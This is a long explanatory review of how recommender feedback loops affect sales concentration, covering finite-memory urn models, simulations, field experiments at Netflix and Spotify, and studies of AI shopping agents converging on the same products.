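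| Memory | Recorded share | Cumulative share after 100,000 purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 purchases | 36 points | 1.2 points |
| 100 purchases | 15 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 purchases | 5 points | 1.6 points |
| Complete | 12 points | 12 points |

When recommendations are based on only the last ten purchases, the shop's recent sales are nearly always lopsided, but its total sales are close to even. When all past purchases count, total sales are often lopsided.

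The difference comes from how often buyers copy each sale. When only recent purchases count, buyers copy each sale directly an average of α times before it drops out of the window. Counting the original purchase and copies of copies, each purchase by taste leads to an average of 1/(1 − α) sales, or ten at α = 0.9. This average is the same for early and late purchases. When all past purchases count, buyers copy early sales far more often than later ones.

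For n purchases, the standard deviation of the cumulative share is approximately

√( b(1 − b)/n ) × 1/(1 − α) × √( 1 − α²/(α + m(1 − α)) ).

The first factor is the value for independent buyers, and the other factors together multiply it by at most 1/(1 − α). For a memory of one purchase, the formula agrees with the variance in *Functional central limit theorem for dependent models with finite memory* (2025). That paper and *Finite-Memory Elephant Random Walk and the Central Limit Theorem for Additive Functionals* (2019) prove that the deviations follow a normal distribution in the long run and shrink at the same rate as for independent choices, however high α is.

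An early lead also fades much faster. In the earlier example with α = 0.9, a product with 80% of the first 1,000 sales needed about a million sales for its expected share to fall to 65%. With a memory of 1,000 purchases, its recorded share falls to 65% after about 3,500 sales.

### Windows that grow with the shop

Many systems count only purchases made within a set number of days or months. That period contains a constant number of purchases if sales are steady, but more and more if the shop is growing. If sales double every year, the last 12 months always contain half of all the purchases ever made.

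Hu and Xue (2026) analyse windows of this kind in *The elephant random walk with proportionally growing recent memory*. In an elephant random walk, each step repeats a randomly chosen earlier step with probability p and otherwise reverses it. This is equivalent to following a past purchase with probability α = 2p − 1 and otherwise tossing a fair coin, so the walk describes a shop with two equally liked products.

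If the window always covers a fraction c of the history, random differences between markets shrink at the usual rate for independent choices only when α is below

(1 + √(1 − c)) / 2.

| Part of the history in the window | Threshold for α |
|---|---|
| All of it | 50% |
| Half | 85% |
| A tenth | 97% |
| A fixed number of purchases | None |

The first row gives the threshold that Hisakado and Mori found for complete records. For the last row, Gut and Stadtmüller had already shown in *Variations of the elephant random walk* (2018) that walks remembering only the latest one or two steps have no threshold. Hu and Xue disproved a conjecture that there would also be no threshold for any window of recent steps, even a growing one.

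A window that covers half of the history therefore gives results between those of a short memory and a complete one. By Hu and Xue's equation with α = 0.9, the record must grow about 940-fold to cut a lead to a tenth with this window, and ten-billion-fold with a complete record. A shop that doubles its cumulative sales every year would need about ten years with the window and 33 with the complete record.

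### When the system recommends the recent best seller

All the systems described so far recommend products in proportion to their recent sales. If the system instead shows only the best seller of the last m purchases, a product can keep its lead for a very long time, but a long enough run of purchases of the rival product can always reverse it.

How likely this is depends on the leader's chance of making each sale while the system recommends it, which is (1 − α)b + α. If the system has recommended the same product for the last m purchases, the number of those purchases that went to the product follows a binomial distribution. The table shows the probability that fewer than half did, for three values of the leader's chance of making each sale. The first two values come from the earlier example with b = 0.6 and α = 0.25, in which B makes 55% of sales while B leads and A makes 70% while A leads.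 The third is close to A's rate in the example with b = 0.55 and α = 0.75.

| Leader's chance of each sale | 11 purchases | 51 purchases | 101 purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| 70% | 8% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 89% | 0.05% | 0.0000000002% | Practically zero |

So a strong leader is fairly safe even when only the last 11 purchases count, while a weak one is still vulnerable when the last 101 count.

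The average length of a lead is easiest to calculate when each new purchase replaces a random one in the memory. With two equally liked products and α = 0.75, a lead lasts an average of about 2,300 purchases for a memory of 11, 200,000 for a memory of 21, and 15 million for a memory of 31. The exact figures would differ if each purchase replaced the oldest one instead, but they should grow about as steeply. Over a long enough time, each product leads half the time and the cumulative shares become equal. With a memory of more than a few dozen purchases, however, the lead may not change even once before a shop closes.

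When buyers prefer one product, a limited memory helps that product. With b = 0.7, α = 0.5 and a complete record of purchases, the less popular product B has a 27% chance of leading forever. With a memory of 11 purchases and random replacement, B leads only 2.6% of the time, because its leads are easier to reverse than A's. A's cumulative share settles at about 84% in every market, instead of at either 85% or 35%. B can no longer lead permanently, but A's share is still 14 percentage points higher than it would be without recommendations.

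A longer memory makes both products' leads last longer, but it helps A more. With b = 0.6 and α = 0.25, A leads 80% of the time if the memory is 11 purchases and 99% of the time if it is 51. B leads only occasionally, but with a memory of 1,001, its leads last about 24,000 purchases on average, which could be days for a large streaming service or many years for a small shop.

Rules with an amplification exponent β above 1 should behave similarly if their response curve has two stable shares. The product's recorded share then fluctuates around one stable share until a run of unusual sales moves it past the unstable crossing and towards the other.

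## Do personalised algorithms concentrate sales in simulations?

Most personalised algorithms do concentrate sales in simulations, although the amount varies greatly between algorithms, and sales tend to gather on a short list of popular items instead of a single product. The models so far could not settle this question because they mostly follow a few products and one shared record. A real shop has thousands of products and customers with different tastes, retrains its system regularly, and shows each customer a different list.

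Personalised lists could keep a market from concentrating on one product. In the earlier example with separate groups of buyers, different products led in different groups, and the market totals hardly changed. But if the same few products appear on most lists, the market behaves much as if everyone saw one bestseller list. Formulas for markets with personalised lists soon become too complicated to work with, so researchers run real algorithms on simulated buyers.

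### Fifty buyers and fifty products

Fleder and Hosanagar followed their two-product model with a simulation of 50 buyers and 50 products. Each buyer and product is a random point on a two-dimensional map, and buyers prefer products close to them. At the start, buyers mostly know the mainstream products near the centre of the map, plus a few near their own positions.

In each round, every buyer purchases one product they know or nothing. The choice follows a logit model, a standard formula in economics in which better options are more likely to be chosen but never certain. A product's weight in the choice is proportional to 1/distance¹⁰, so a product twice as far away is about a thousand times less likely to be chosen. A recommendation makes the buyer permanently aware of the product and, for that one purchase, multiplies its weight by e^δ. In the main version δ is 5, so a recommendation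 multiplies the weight by 148, equivalent to moving the product about 40% closer.

The simulation first runs without recommendations and then with one of two recommenders. The basic collaborative filter recommends the product that sold best among similar buyers. The discounting filter divides each product's sales to similar buyers by its total sales, so it would recommend a product with 3 of its 10 sales to similar buyers over one with 8 of its 100. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulated markets.

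| | No recommendations | Basic filter | Discounting filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Products an average buyer knew | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Different products an average buyer bought | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Fleder and Hosanagar chose the settings so that the starting value of 0.72 matched estimates for real sales of clothing, music and books. They were surprised that the discounting filter also raised concentration, which it did in 83% of runs. Its weakness is that a product with no sales among similar buyers scores zero, no matter what number the filter divides by.

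Most of the increase came from δ, the extra weight given to recommended products. When δ was zero, recommendations only informed buyers, and the Gini coefficient rose by 1.4% under the basic filter and fell by 1.4% under the discounting filter.

The basic personalised filter concentrated the market as much as a system that showed everyone the overall best seller. Many buyers ignore the overall best seller because it doesn't suit them, but they more often accept a product that is popular among similar people because it is closer to their taste. Personalised recommendations vary more between buyers, but they also raise the following probability α.

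Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated goods that people buy only once, such as novels, which the model of Bressan and colleagues left out. Without repeat purchases, the basic filter still concentrated sales because it kept recommending products that others had already bought. The discounting filter could reduce concentration in this case.

### More variety for each buyer, less in the market

Under the discounting filter, the average person bought more distinct products while total sales became more concentrated. A small example shows how both can happen. Four customers each make ten purchases in a period. Each has a different favourite product, and all occasionally buy coffee.

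| Period | Each customer's purchases | Gini coefficient of one customer's purchases | Coffee's share of all sales | Gini coefficient of all sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recommendations | 9 of the favourite, 1 coffee | 0.40 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Soon after | 5 of the favourite, 5 coffee | 0 | 50% | 0.30 |
| Later | 2 of the favourite, 8 coffee | 0.30 | 80% | 0.60 |

Soon after the shop starts recommending coffee, each customer's purchases are perfectly balanced. But all four customers have added coffee, so it dominates the shop's sales. If coffee keeps gaining, each customer's purchases become one-sided again, this time in favour of coffee. They are still more even than before the recommendations, so comparing only the first and last rows would suggest that the system had increased variety, even though it has fallen since the second period.

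### Repeated retraining and fixed-length histories

Chaney and colleagues compared different retraining schedules, which Fleder and Hosanagar had not done, by simulating 100 users who each consumed any item at most once. In one version, they trained the algorithms only once, after 50 rounds. Users with similar tastes then became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but this difference soon disappeared. In the other version, they retrained the algorithms in each of 90 rounds, and users grew ever more alike without getting more out of what they consumed. The users who lost most compared with ideal recommendations were generally those whose behaviour had become most similar to another user's.

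How similar users became did not determine how sales were divided. Matrix factorisation, which fits the short lists of numbers described in the first section, produced more unequal consumption than a filter based on item attributes, although both made users about equally similar.

A simulation by Zeng, Yeung and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems*, is especially relevant to systems with a limited memory. It starts from film ratings by 943 users of the website MovieLens and 1,014 Netflix customers. In each round, every user adds a new film and the system deletes that user's oldest one, so histories keep a fixed length and contain only recent choices.

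The recommender in this simulation scores the similarity of two films by dividing the number of viewers they share by the product of their audience sizes raised to a power θ. A higher θ discounts popularity more. Suppose a user liked a film with 100 viewers, which shares 40 viewers with a blockbuster seen by 400 people and five with a niche film seen by ten. The blockbuster scores eight times as high as the niche film when θ = 0, but the niche film scores five times as high when θ = 1.

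When users chose only from recommendations, the Gini coefficient on the MovieLens data rose from 0.67 to 0.88 with θ = 0 and fell to 0.31 with θ = 1. On the Netflix data, it rose from 0.82 to 0.95 with θ = 0 and fell to 0.28 with θ = 1. With a short memory, recommendations could therefore make choices more or less concentrated, depending on the ranking rule.

The order of events also mattered. After θ = 1 had spread choices evenly, a switch to θ = 0 concentrated them fully, but a later switch back to θ = 1 only partly reversed the concentration. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to lost information, because the system cannot recommend a film that has dropped out of the histories. In the urn models with a short memory, losing products could recover because some buyers kept choosing them by taste. In a large catalogue, few buyers may know a forgotten product, and the reversal was still only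 partial when users made some choices without recommendations.

### Two years of simulated Amazon purchases

More recent simulations use actual purchase histories and current algorithms. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses records that more than 5,000 Amazon customers volunteered, keeping only the 2,191 who bought something every month. Its "items" are 1,561 product categories, such as vitamins, not individual products.

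The simulation starts from six months of real purchases and runs for 24 months. On each simulated day, the same customers shop as on that day in the real data, and they buy the same number of items. The loop is the same as in the first section. With probability α, a customer picks from a personal list of 20 items, and otherwise chooses without it. Customers are more likely to pick higher-scoring items from the list. The algorithm is retrained each month on the latest four months of data.

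The researchers tested six values of α from 0 to 1 and ran each setting three times. They compared seven recommenders, one of which lists the most popular items. The other six are collaborative filters: a product-to-product comparison (ItemKNN), matrix factorisation (BPR), a neural-network version of it (NeuMF), a neural network that compresses purchase histories (MultiVAE), and two methods that analyse the network linking customers to the items they bought (LightGCN and SpectralCF).

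As α rose from 0 to 1, each customer's purchases became more even under every algorithm. The average individual Gini coefficient fell by about 11% with LightGCN and 35% with NeuMF. Medium and heavy buyers accounted for most of this change. The purchases of the 10% of customers who bought least hardly changed, probably because the system had too little data about them.

Total sales became more concentrated under most algorithms, by up to 28% with LightGCN. When all customers followed its recommendations, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular items, just enough to fill one list. Purchases of everything else practically stopped. The average overlap between two customers' purchases more than doubled.

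NeuMF was the exception. It made total sales more concentrated at intermediate values of α, but at α = 1 they were about as concentrated as with no recommendations, and customers' purchases overlapped up to 33% less. Niche items sold more under NeuMF, though mostly to people who already bought them. It was also the most accurate of the seven at predicting purchases, so on these data a shop would not have had to give up accuracy to avoid concentration.

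Even LightGCN did not create a monopoly. If 20 of the 1,561 items each made 5% of sales, the Gini coefficient would be 0.99, but no item would be close to dominant. A high Gini coefficient therefore cannot show whether one item sold far more than the other top sellers. The simulation also cannot show whether one brand of vitamins would outsell the others.

### Retail and music

In their 2026 study, Barlacchi and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight algorithms and added listening histories from the music service Last.fm. After filtering, the retail data covered 1,021 customers and 1,448 items, and the music data covered 366 listeners and 9,254 artists. The simulations again lasted 24 months, with monthly retraining and lists of 20. For the first year, the system trained on all the data up to that point. After that, it trained on the latest 12 months of data plus all the data from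 before the simulation.

On the retail data, concentration generally rose with α. The increase was largest with SpectralCF, where the Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone did. It was smallest with ItemKNN, which also increased sales of mid-ranked and niche items. In one example with SpectralCF, raising α from 0.2 to 0.8 increased coffee purchases by 36% and cut electrical outlet purchases by 86%.

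The paper also reports how much of the catalogue each algorithm recommended in a test before the loop began. These figures predict the later concentration well. In the table, accuracy is scored from 0 to 1 and is higher when the items customers went on to buy are nearer the top of the list.

| Algorithm | Share of retail items recommended | Accuracy | Rise in concentration with α |
|---|---|---|---|
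| SpectralCF | 2% | 0.20 | Steep |
| DCN-V2 | 4% | 0.17 | Steep |
| BPR | 7% | 0.25 | Steep |
| NGCF | 39% | 0.23 | Flattens out |
| NeuMF | 41% | 0.30 | Flattens out |
| DeepFM | 56% | 0.11 | Flattens out |
| ItemKNN | 61% | 0.12 | Flattens out, smallest overall |
| SGL | 71% | 0.36 | Flattens out |

The three algorithms that increased concentration most each recommended less than a tenth of the items across all customers. SpectralCF recommended only about 25 of the 1,448 items, so most customers must have received much the same list. These three algorithms also made customers' purchases the most similar. Accuracy predicted the increase in concentration much less well than the share of items recommended. The most accurate algorithm, SGL, and the least accurate, DeepFM, were both in the group with smaller increases.

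An algorithm's effect can also vary between studies. SpectralCF had the most extreme effect in the 2026 study but only a moderate effect on customers' similarity in the 2025 study, although both used data from the same collection. The studies used different filters, training periods and settings, any of which could explain the difference, so a shop would have to test its own version to know its effect.

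Recommendations affected music much less. Most algorithms raised concentration slightly at intermediate values of α, and ItemKNN produced a more even distribution than the others. Top artists gained plays mainly because their existing listeners played them more often, whereas popular items in the retail data gained new buyers.

### Why individual variety fell over time

The 2025 simulation compared users after 24 months, when those who followed recommendations more often had more varied purchases. Barlacchi and colleagues found the same in 2026, clearly for music but only slightly for retail. But when they tracked the simulated users from month to month, variety fell throughout, for every value of α. A higher α made purchases more varied at the start but did not stop the decline. They conclude that the apparent gain in variety is an illusion created by measuring it only at the end.

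The coffee example shows how recommendations could cause such a decline, but something else must also have narrowed people's choices here, because the tested values of α include zero.

One likely cause is the rule for choices made without the list. It draws 40% of a user's options from items that are popular with everyone, 40% from items the user bought before and only 20% from items new to the user. Leaving aside a small bonus for rare items and random noise, the formula then gives an item with s past sales a weight of

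(1 + s)^(G/τ),

where G is the Gini coefficient of the user's own purchases and τ measures how readily the user tries new things. This is the power rule from the earlier theory, with G/τ in place of the amplification exponent β. If τ is 0.5, a user with G = 0.5 has an exponent of 1. If that user's purchases become less even and G rises to 0.6, the exponent rises to 1.2, which favours popular items further. The simulated users would therefore be in a feedback loop even if the shop switched off its recommender.

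The measure may also contribute. It adds up everything a user has bought and ignores items the user never bought. Someone with a constant taste for three products, in the ratio 60 to 30 to 10, may at first buy each once, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0. As purchases accumulate, the coefficient approaches 0.33 without any change in taste. Someone who buys only coffee also gets a 0, the value for perfect variety. A count of different items bought each month would be easier to interpret.

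### Changes that weaken the loop

Discounting popular products is the most direct remedy, and its effect depends on the strength of the discount. In Zeng and colleagues' simulation, concentration hardly changed until the discount parameter θ reached about 0.6, then fell quickly. Accuracy was highest at nearly the same value. Keeping the Gini coefficient at its original level reduced accuracy to 17% below its best on the MovieLens data and 12% below on the Netflix data. Zeng and colleagues measured accuracy only once, before the loop started, so the long-run effect on accuracy is unknown.

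Discounting also needs enough data to work. When Zeng and colleagues deleted many of the ratings at random, concentration was high even with the strongest discount, because films with only a few viewers soon lost all of them and disappeared from the recommendations. This agrees with the hysteresis in the same model and suggests that a shop should begin discounting before its niche products run out of recent sales.

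A system can address the lack of data directly by exploring, which means deliberately showing products it knows little about so that they have a chance to sell. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) compares five recommender models by how fast a user's interest in any item moves away from its starting point. Apart from random recommendations, a method called UCB produced the slowest drift with a large catalogue. UCB shows every untested item before it settles on favourites. With 10,000 items, the drift stayed slow for the entire simulation, but it would speed up once the system had tried everything. The paper therefore argues for continual random exploration and a steady supply of new items.

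Exploration also has a drawback, because some of the products shown will suit nobody. Fleder and Hosanagar tested an extreme version that recommended only the lowest-selling product, which cut the Gini coefficient from 0.72 to 0.45. Recommending the median seller cut it to 0.61.

A shop can also correct its data instead of its ranking. Chaney and colleagues weighted purchases differently during training to account for the influence of earlier recommendations. In a preliminary test, users became less alike and got more out of the system, so the correction need not involve the trade-off of popularity discounts.

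Whether a recommender concentrates sales also depends on what it replaces. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, a shop that replaced a list of its five best sellers with the basic filter would lower the Gini coefficient from 0.85 to 0.81. Replacing the list with the discounting filter would lower it to 0.74.

### When tastes follow recommendations

Apart from the 2019 comparison of five recommender models, these simulations keep people's tastes fixed or use a set rule for their independent choices. In the theorems, too, buyers who ignore the recommendations pull a product's share back towards b, the share it would have without recommendations. If people come to like what the system shows them, b rises.

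A simple extension of the response curve, derived here, gives an idea of the consequences. Suppose a fraction s of each buyer's taste adapts to the product's recorded share x, while the rest stays at an original value b₀. The unaided share is then (1 − s)b₀ + sx. With proportional recommendations, this has the same effect as raising the following probability from α to

α + (1 − α)s.

If α and s are both 0.5, the market behaves as if α were 0.75. An early lead still fades, but the purchase record must grow 16-fold, instead of fourfold, to halve it. The market becomes a Pólya urn, in which chance decides the final shares, only if tastes adapt completely (s = 1).

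Adapting tastes also make lock-in easier when the system favours leading products more than in proportion to their past sales. For two equally liked products, the condition for lock-in changes from αβ > 1 to αβ + (1 − α)s > 1. With α = 0.4 and β = 2, an early lead fades if tastes are fixed, but it can last if half of each buyer's taste adapts (s = 0.5).

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, combine drifting tastes with exploration. Their system estimates a user's taste from feedback and recommends each product with a probability proportional to e^(a × estimated appeal). The system explores less as a increases, and when a is large it nearly always shows the apparent favourite. After each recommendation, the user's taste moves a little towards the product shown, in smaller and smaller steps. The system estimates tastes as if they were fixed.

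With two unrelated products, the threshold is a = 2. Suppose 60% of a user's taste is for product A and the system has estimated this correctly. With a = 1, the system recommends A 55% of the time, so the taste moves back towards an even split. With a = 3, it recommends A 65% of the time, and the taste for A grows until it reaches 93%. If the user had initially leaned towards B, the taste for B would have reached 93% instead.

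Lankireddy and colleagues prove that, for any number of products, only one long-run taste is possible if a is below 2/‖W‖², where W is a table of the products' attributes and ‖W‖ measures its size. This condition can be much stricter than necessary. In their example with three products, it requires a to be below 1, yet users with different initial tastes still ended up with the same taste at a = 7. At a = 8, their initial tastes made a lasting difference. When several people use the system, those who use it most influence what the others come to like.

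In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about a system based on matrix factorisation. In their model, users always like suitable items slightly more than the system predicts and unsuitable ones slightly less. The system adjusts its predictions to match, but users then respond more strongly than the new predictions. This would stop only if a user had no preferences at all, and even the smallest leaning would start it again. So preferences keep getting stronger unless someone intervenes.

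The two models differ mainly in what they assume about people. Lankireddy and colleagues assume that tastes become more fixed with experience and stay within the range of available products, while Kalimeris and colleagues assume that users' tastes are always stronger than the system estimates. Neither model calculates market shares. Stronger individual tastes would concentrate a market only if many people's tastes moved towards the same products. If they moved towards different products, sales could become more even.

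### What the simulations assume

The rule for independent choices matters most, because it sets the baseline. In the simulations based on Amazon data, this rule already favours popular items, so the results with α = 0 do not represent a market of people with fixed tastes. The customers in the original data had also seen Amazon's own recommendations. Comparisons between algorithms are therefore more reliable than estimates of how much any of them would concentrate sales in a real shop. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge that their rule leaves out price sensitivity, brand loyalty and the search for novelty.

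The researchers also set α themselves. Many of the largest effects occur at α = 1, when nobody chooses independently, but a value of 0.2 or 0.5 is more plausible for most shops. Because α is constant, simulated users accept bad lists as readily as good ones. Real customers would probably start to ignore a list that showed everyone the same 20 items. Fleder and Hosanagar's simulated buyers can ignore a recommendation, because they weigh the recommended product against the others they know.

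None of the simulations includes sellers, who could cut prices, advertise or withdraw products that no longer sell. Most also keep the catalogue fixed, but Chaney and colleagues add ten new items each round.

Twenty-four months of retraining is short compared with the slow processes in the theorems. In the 2026 simulations, concentration rose more slowly towards the end, which Barlacchi and colleagues interpret as levelling off. But they measured concentration in total sales since the start, which responds less and less to new purchases in any case. Monthly sales would show more clearly whether the market had settled. Neither of their studies varied the memory length, so we cannot tell from the four-month and 12-month windows how forgetting old purchases affects concentration. Barlacchi and colleagues leave the frequency of retraining as a question for future work.

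Real sales data offer only a loose check. Zeng and colleagues found that the most popular items at Netflix, Amazon and MovieLens gained share over the years, as their model predicts, but advertising or changes in the catalogue could also have caused this.

The simulations also provide little evidence on whether chance determines which products sell most. Barlacchi and colleagues start every run from the same purchase data and report averages over three or five runs, so the items that lead at the end may be those that led at the beginning. To test for lock-in, researchers would need to rerun the same market many times with slightly different first purchases and check whether the same products end up in the lead.

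## What have experiments with people and AI shopping agents found?

Researchers have rerun one market many times with real people, and the winners did vary from run to run. In the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), 14,341 participants listened to songs by unknown bands and downloaded the ones they liked. The simulations had to assume a following probability, but these participants decided for themselves how much attention to pay to other people's choices.

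### Parallel worlds

Salganik and colleagues ran two experiments with the same 48 songs. In each, they assigned each participant at random to one of nine separate "worlds". Participants in eight of the worlds saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song, while those in the ninth saw no counts. The songs appeared in a randomly arranged grid in the first experiment and in order of downloads in the second.

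Each world is one run of the feedback loop. The songs are the same in every world and random assignment makes the audiences alike, so the worlds can produce different hits only because of chance and the feedback that magnifies it. The world without counts gives a direct estimate of each song's unaided share, b.

A shop's sales data record only one run, so they can't provide this test. If a song makes up 10% of sales, perhaps 10% of buyers would have chosen it anyway, or perhaps only 3% would have and a lucky first week raised its share. The sales data can look the same in both cases. More data from the same shop doesn't solve the problem, because its later sales depend on the same early ones.

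Worlds would differ a little even if nobody saw the download counts. If two worlds each had 1,500 independent downloads, and 2% of people tended to choose a particular song, its share would typically differ between the worlds by about 0.4 percentage points. Music Lab measures unpredictability by averaging such differences over all songs and all 28 pairs of its eight worlds. This average is evidence of feedback only if it exceeds the difference between two random halves of the world without counts.

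It exceeded that difference in both experiments. Download counts also made success more unequal, and both effects were larger when the songs appeared in order of popularity. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could have almost any level of success.

### Did the early leads last?

Music Lab had about 800 participants per world on average, too few to show where the shares would have settled, but the direction of change is still informative. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) applied a method from an earlier reanalysis to the original data. They divided each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and correlated the ranking of songs in each half with the ranking in the world without counts. A correlation of 1 would mean that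 the two rankings were identical.

| Display | Earlier half | Later half | Worlds in which the correlation rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts in a random grid | 0.63 | 0.77 | 8 of 8 |
| Songs listed by downloads | 0.58 | 0.66 | 7 of 8 |

Later downloads matched people's own tastes better than earlier ones did. This is consistent with early leads fading slowly, as they do in the theory when some buyers choose for themselves. A few songs could still have kept their leads, especially in the ordered list, where the correlation between downloads and tastes was lower and rose less.

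In a second study, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking of songs, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Among 12,207 participants, the false popularity of most songs became real over time, but the songs with the most appeal eventually regained their popularity.

In both studies, everyone in a world saw the same counts. Music Lab therefore tested popularity lists, and it cannot show whether a collaborative filter that gives each customer a different list would have the same effect.

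### A retailer and a music service

Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested collaborative filters in a randomised experiment at a large North American retailer, with 82,290 products and 1,138,238 users. Compared with no recommendations, the filters reduced the diversity of sales across a wide range of product categories. Filters based on purchases had a larger effect than filters based on product views. One likely reason is that people view many more products than they buy, so a little-known product has more views than sales for the filter to learn from.

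An experiment at Spotify found evidence of the opposite effect. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) compared personalised recommendations with non-personalised ones. According to Aridor and colleagues' summary, personalisation can increase use of the service while spreading total consumption over more products. Holtz and colleagues also saw changes in what users streamed from parts of the app outside the experiment. They suggest that recommendations can affect what people choose on their own, in which case b is less fixed than most of the theorems assume.

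The two results are compatible because the retailer's filters were compared with no recommendations, while Spotify's personalised list was compared with another list. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulations, too, a filter's effect depended on what it replaced.

Both experiments divided the users of a single market into groups. This design measures how recommendations change people's choices, but it doesn't test for lock-in because it can't show whether the same products would win if the market started over.

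### Two months of improvements at Netflix

The experiment by Aridor and colleagues is larger and more recent. For 60 days between February and April 2025, Netflix kept some subscribers on the recommender as it stood at the start, while others received every improvement it released. The two groups totaled 8,559,252 subscribers.

The improvements were routine. Engineers changed the structure and training of the ranking models, reweighted signals such as viewing time and thumbs ratings, added specialised rankers for parts of the interface and updated the input data. None of the changes targeted titles by popularity.

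| Outcome | Change compared with the frozen recommender |
|---|---|
| HHI of recommendations | −5.7% |
| HHI of plays | −1.2% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Number of different titles a subscriber played | +1.2% |
| Share of sessions' first plays that came from recommendations | +0.5% |

These are all relative changes. Dividing 1 by the HHI makes their size easier to judge, because it gives the number of equally popular titles that would produce the same concentration. If that number had been 200 for plays, a 1.2% fall in the HHI would raise it to about 202. The change is small, but it comes from only two months of work on a system that Netflix has been improving for two decades. Plays changed less than recommendations, probably in part because subscribers also search for titles and continue series they have started.

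Aridor and colleagues then divided the titles into three groups by number of plays. The top 5%, which they call superstars, lost share in both recommendations and plays. Nearly all of that share went to the next 45%, the "middle tail". The least popular half of the catalogue hardly gained any.

### Why the middle gained

Aridor and colleagues attribute this to a weakening of the default to popular titles described in the first section. In their more detailed model, the system scores a title by adding its general appeal, which the system knows, to an estimate of how well it suits the viewer, which the system must infer from noisy data. The noisier the data, the more the system shrinks this estimate towards zero.

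If personal tastes have a variance of 1 and the data have precision p (1 divided by the variance of the noise), the system multiplies the personal signal by

p / (1 + p).

Suppose a hit is 0.8 points ahead of a moderately popular film in general appeal. The system has no sign that the hit suits a certain viewer better or worse than average, but the viewer's history gives a personal signal of 2 points for the other film. With a precision of 0.5, the system counts a third of that signal, or 0.67 points, and recommends the hit. A better algorithm that doubles the precision counts half of it, or 1 point, and recommends the other film.

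For an obscure film, the same improvement might raise the precision from 0.05 to 0.1. The system would then count 9% of the signal instead of 5%, still far too little to overcome the hit's lead. Superstars also gain little, because the system already finds most of the viewers who like them best. In this model, the middle gains most only at an intermediate stage of technology. Improving a much cruder system would mainly make it better at recommending superstars, while improving a nearly perfect one would mainly help it recommend the long tail.

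Subscribers watched slightly more with the new recommendations and started more often from a recommendation, which supports this account. If the recommendations had been more varied but less suitable, subscribers could have searched for the hits or watched less. However, the titles that subscribers played were, on average, no better a match than before. The share they watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly, perhaps because the better recommendations led them to try some titles they would otherwise have skipped.

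### How far the Netflix result reaches

Both groups had a modern recommender, so the experiment cannot show whether Netflix's recommendations concentrate viewing compared with having no recommender. Each improvement could reduce concentration a little while the system as a whole still increased it. Netflix subscribers also pay a fixed fee and can play another title at no extra cost, whereas shoppers pay for each product and may be less willing to try an unfamiliar one.

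The experiment is even less informative about long-run feedback. Aridor and colleagues do not report whether the frozen system kept learning from new plays, or whether plays from both groups trained the same models. If both groups' plays trained the same models, a title that became more popular in one group would also have risen in the other group's recommendations, and the measured difference would be too small. Both groups might then have shared essentially one record of plays with all other Netflix members. To measure the feedback loop, Netflix would need to give several large groups of subscribers separate records, like the worlds in Music Lab.

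All the authors worked at Netflix during the project, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. Its size and random assignment make the direction of the result credible, but how far the result applies to other companies is unknown.

### When the buyer is an AI agent

In all these experiments, a person made the final choice, but that is starting to change. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) distinguish assistance, where the AI draws up a shortlist and the buyer chooses from it, from delegation, where an AI agent chooses the product and the buyer only approves the purchase.

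AI shopping agents can concentrate sales on one product without any feedback from past purchases. Suppose a thousand people ask the same model to buy a stapler, and it ranks the same one first each time. That stapler sells a thousand times even if the agents have no sales data. If the shop deleted its sales records and started again, the agents would still choose that stapler, whereas a popularity loop could produce a different winner.

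Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured agents' choices in a mock online shop. Each agent saw eight products of one kind, taken from real Amazon listings, and had to pick one for a typical customer. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each of eight product categories, shuffling the products' positions on the page. Some choices were very uneven. Certain stapler brands, for instance, never sold. Choices also differed by model. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25%.

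A product that leads because AI agents share the same judgement can lose that lead when the model changes. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the favourite office lamp and the favourite toilet paper both changed, and one washing machine brand lost about 26 percentage points of market share, even though the listings were the same. A shop that saw only its sales figures might mistake such a shift for a change in customers' tastes.

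### The same favourite on the first day

In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) followed agents for longer in a simulated freight market. Fifty agents, acting for companies with goods to ship, chose among 20 trucking firms every day for 30 days. They saw each firm's prices, customer ratings, capacity and specialities. On the first day, before any agent could react to the others, the favourite firm was the first choice of 14 to 37 of the 50 agents, depending on the run. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the same favourite when given the same set of firms.

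The concentration then fell. The three leading firms together received 79% of first choices on the first day, but 42% of a running record by the end of the month. The favourite could not carry everyone's goods, so the market sent many agents to other firms, and rising prices at the favourite sped this up. Most products in an online shop have no such limit. For example, a publisher can sell any number of copies of an e-book.

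Ezaki and colleagues also found that showing how popular each firm had recently been had no clear effect on concentration. Dividing the agents among the three companies' models didn't clearly reduce it either, which makes sense if the models favour the same firm. The final concentration varied widely between runs, but each run used a new set of firms, so the results don't show how much of this variation came from early chance events. Testing that would require several runs with the same firms.

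### Do agents prefer what is already popular?

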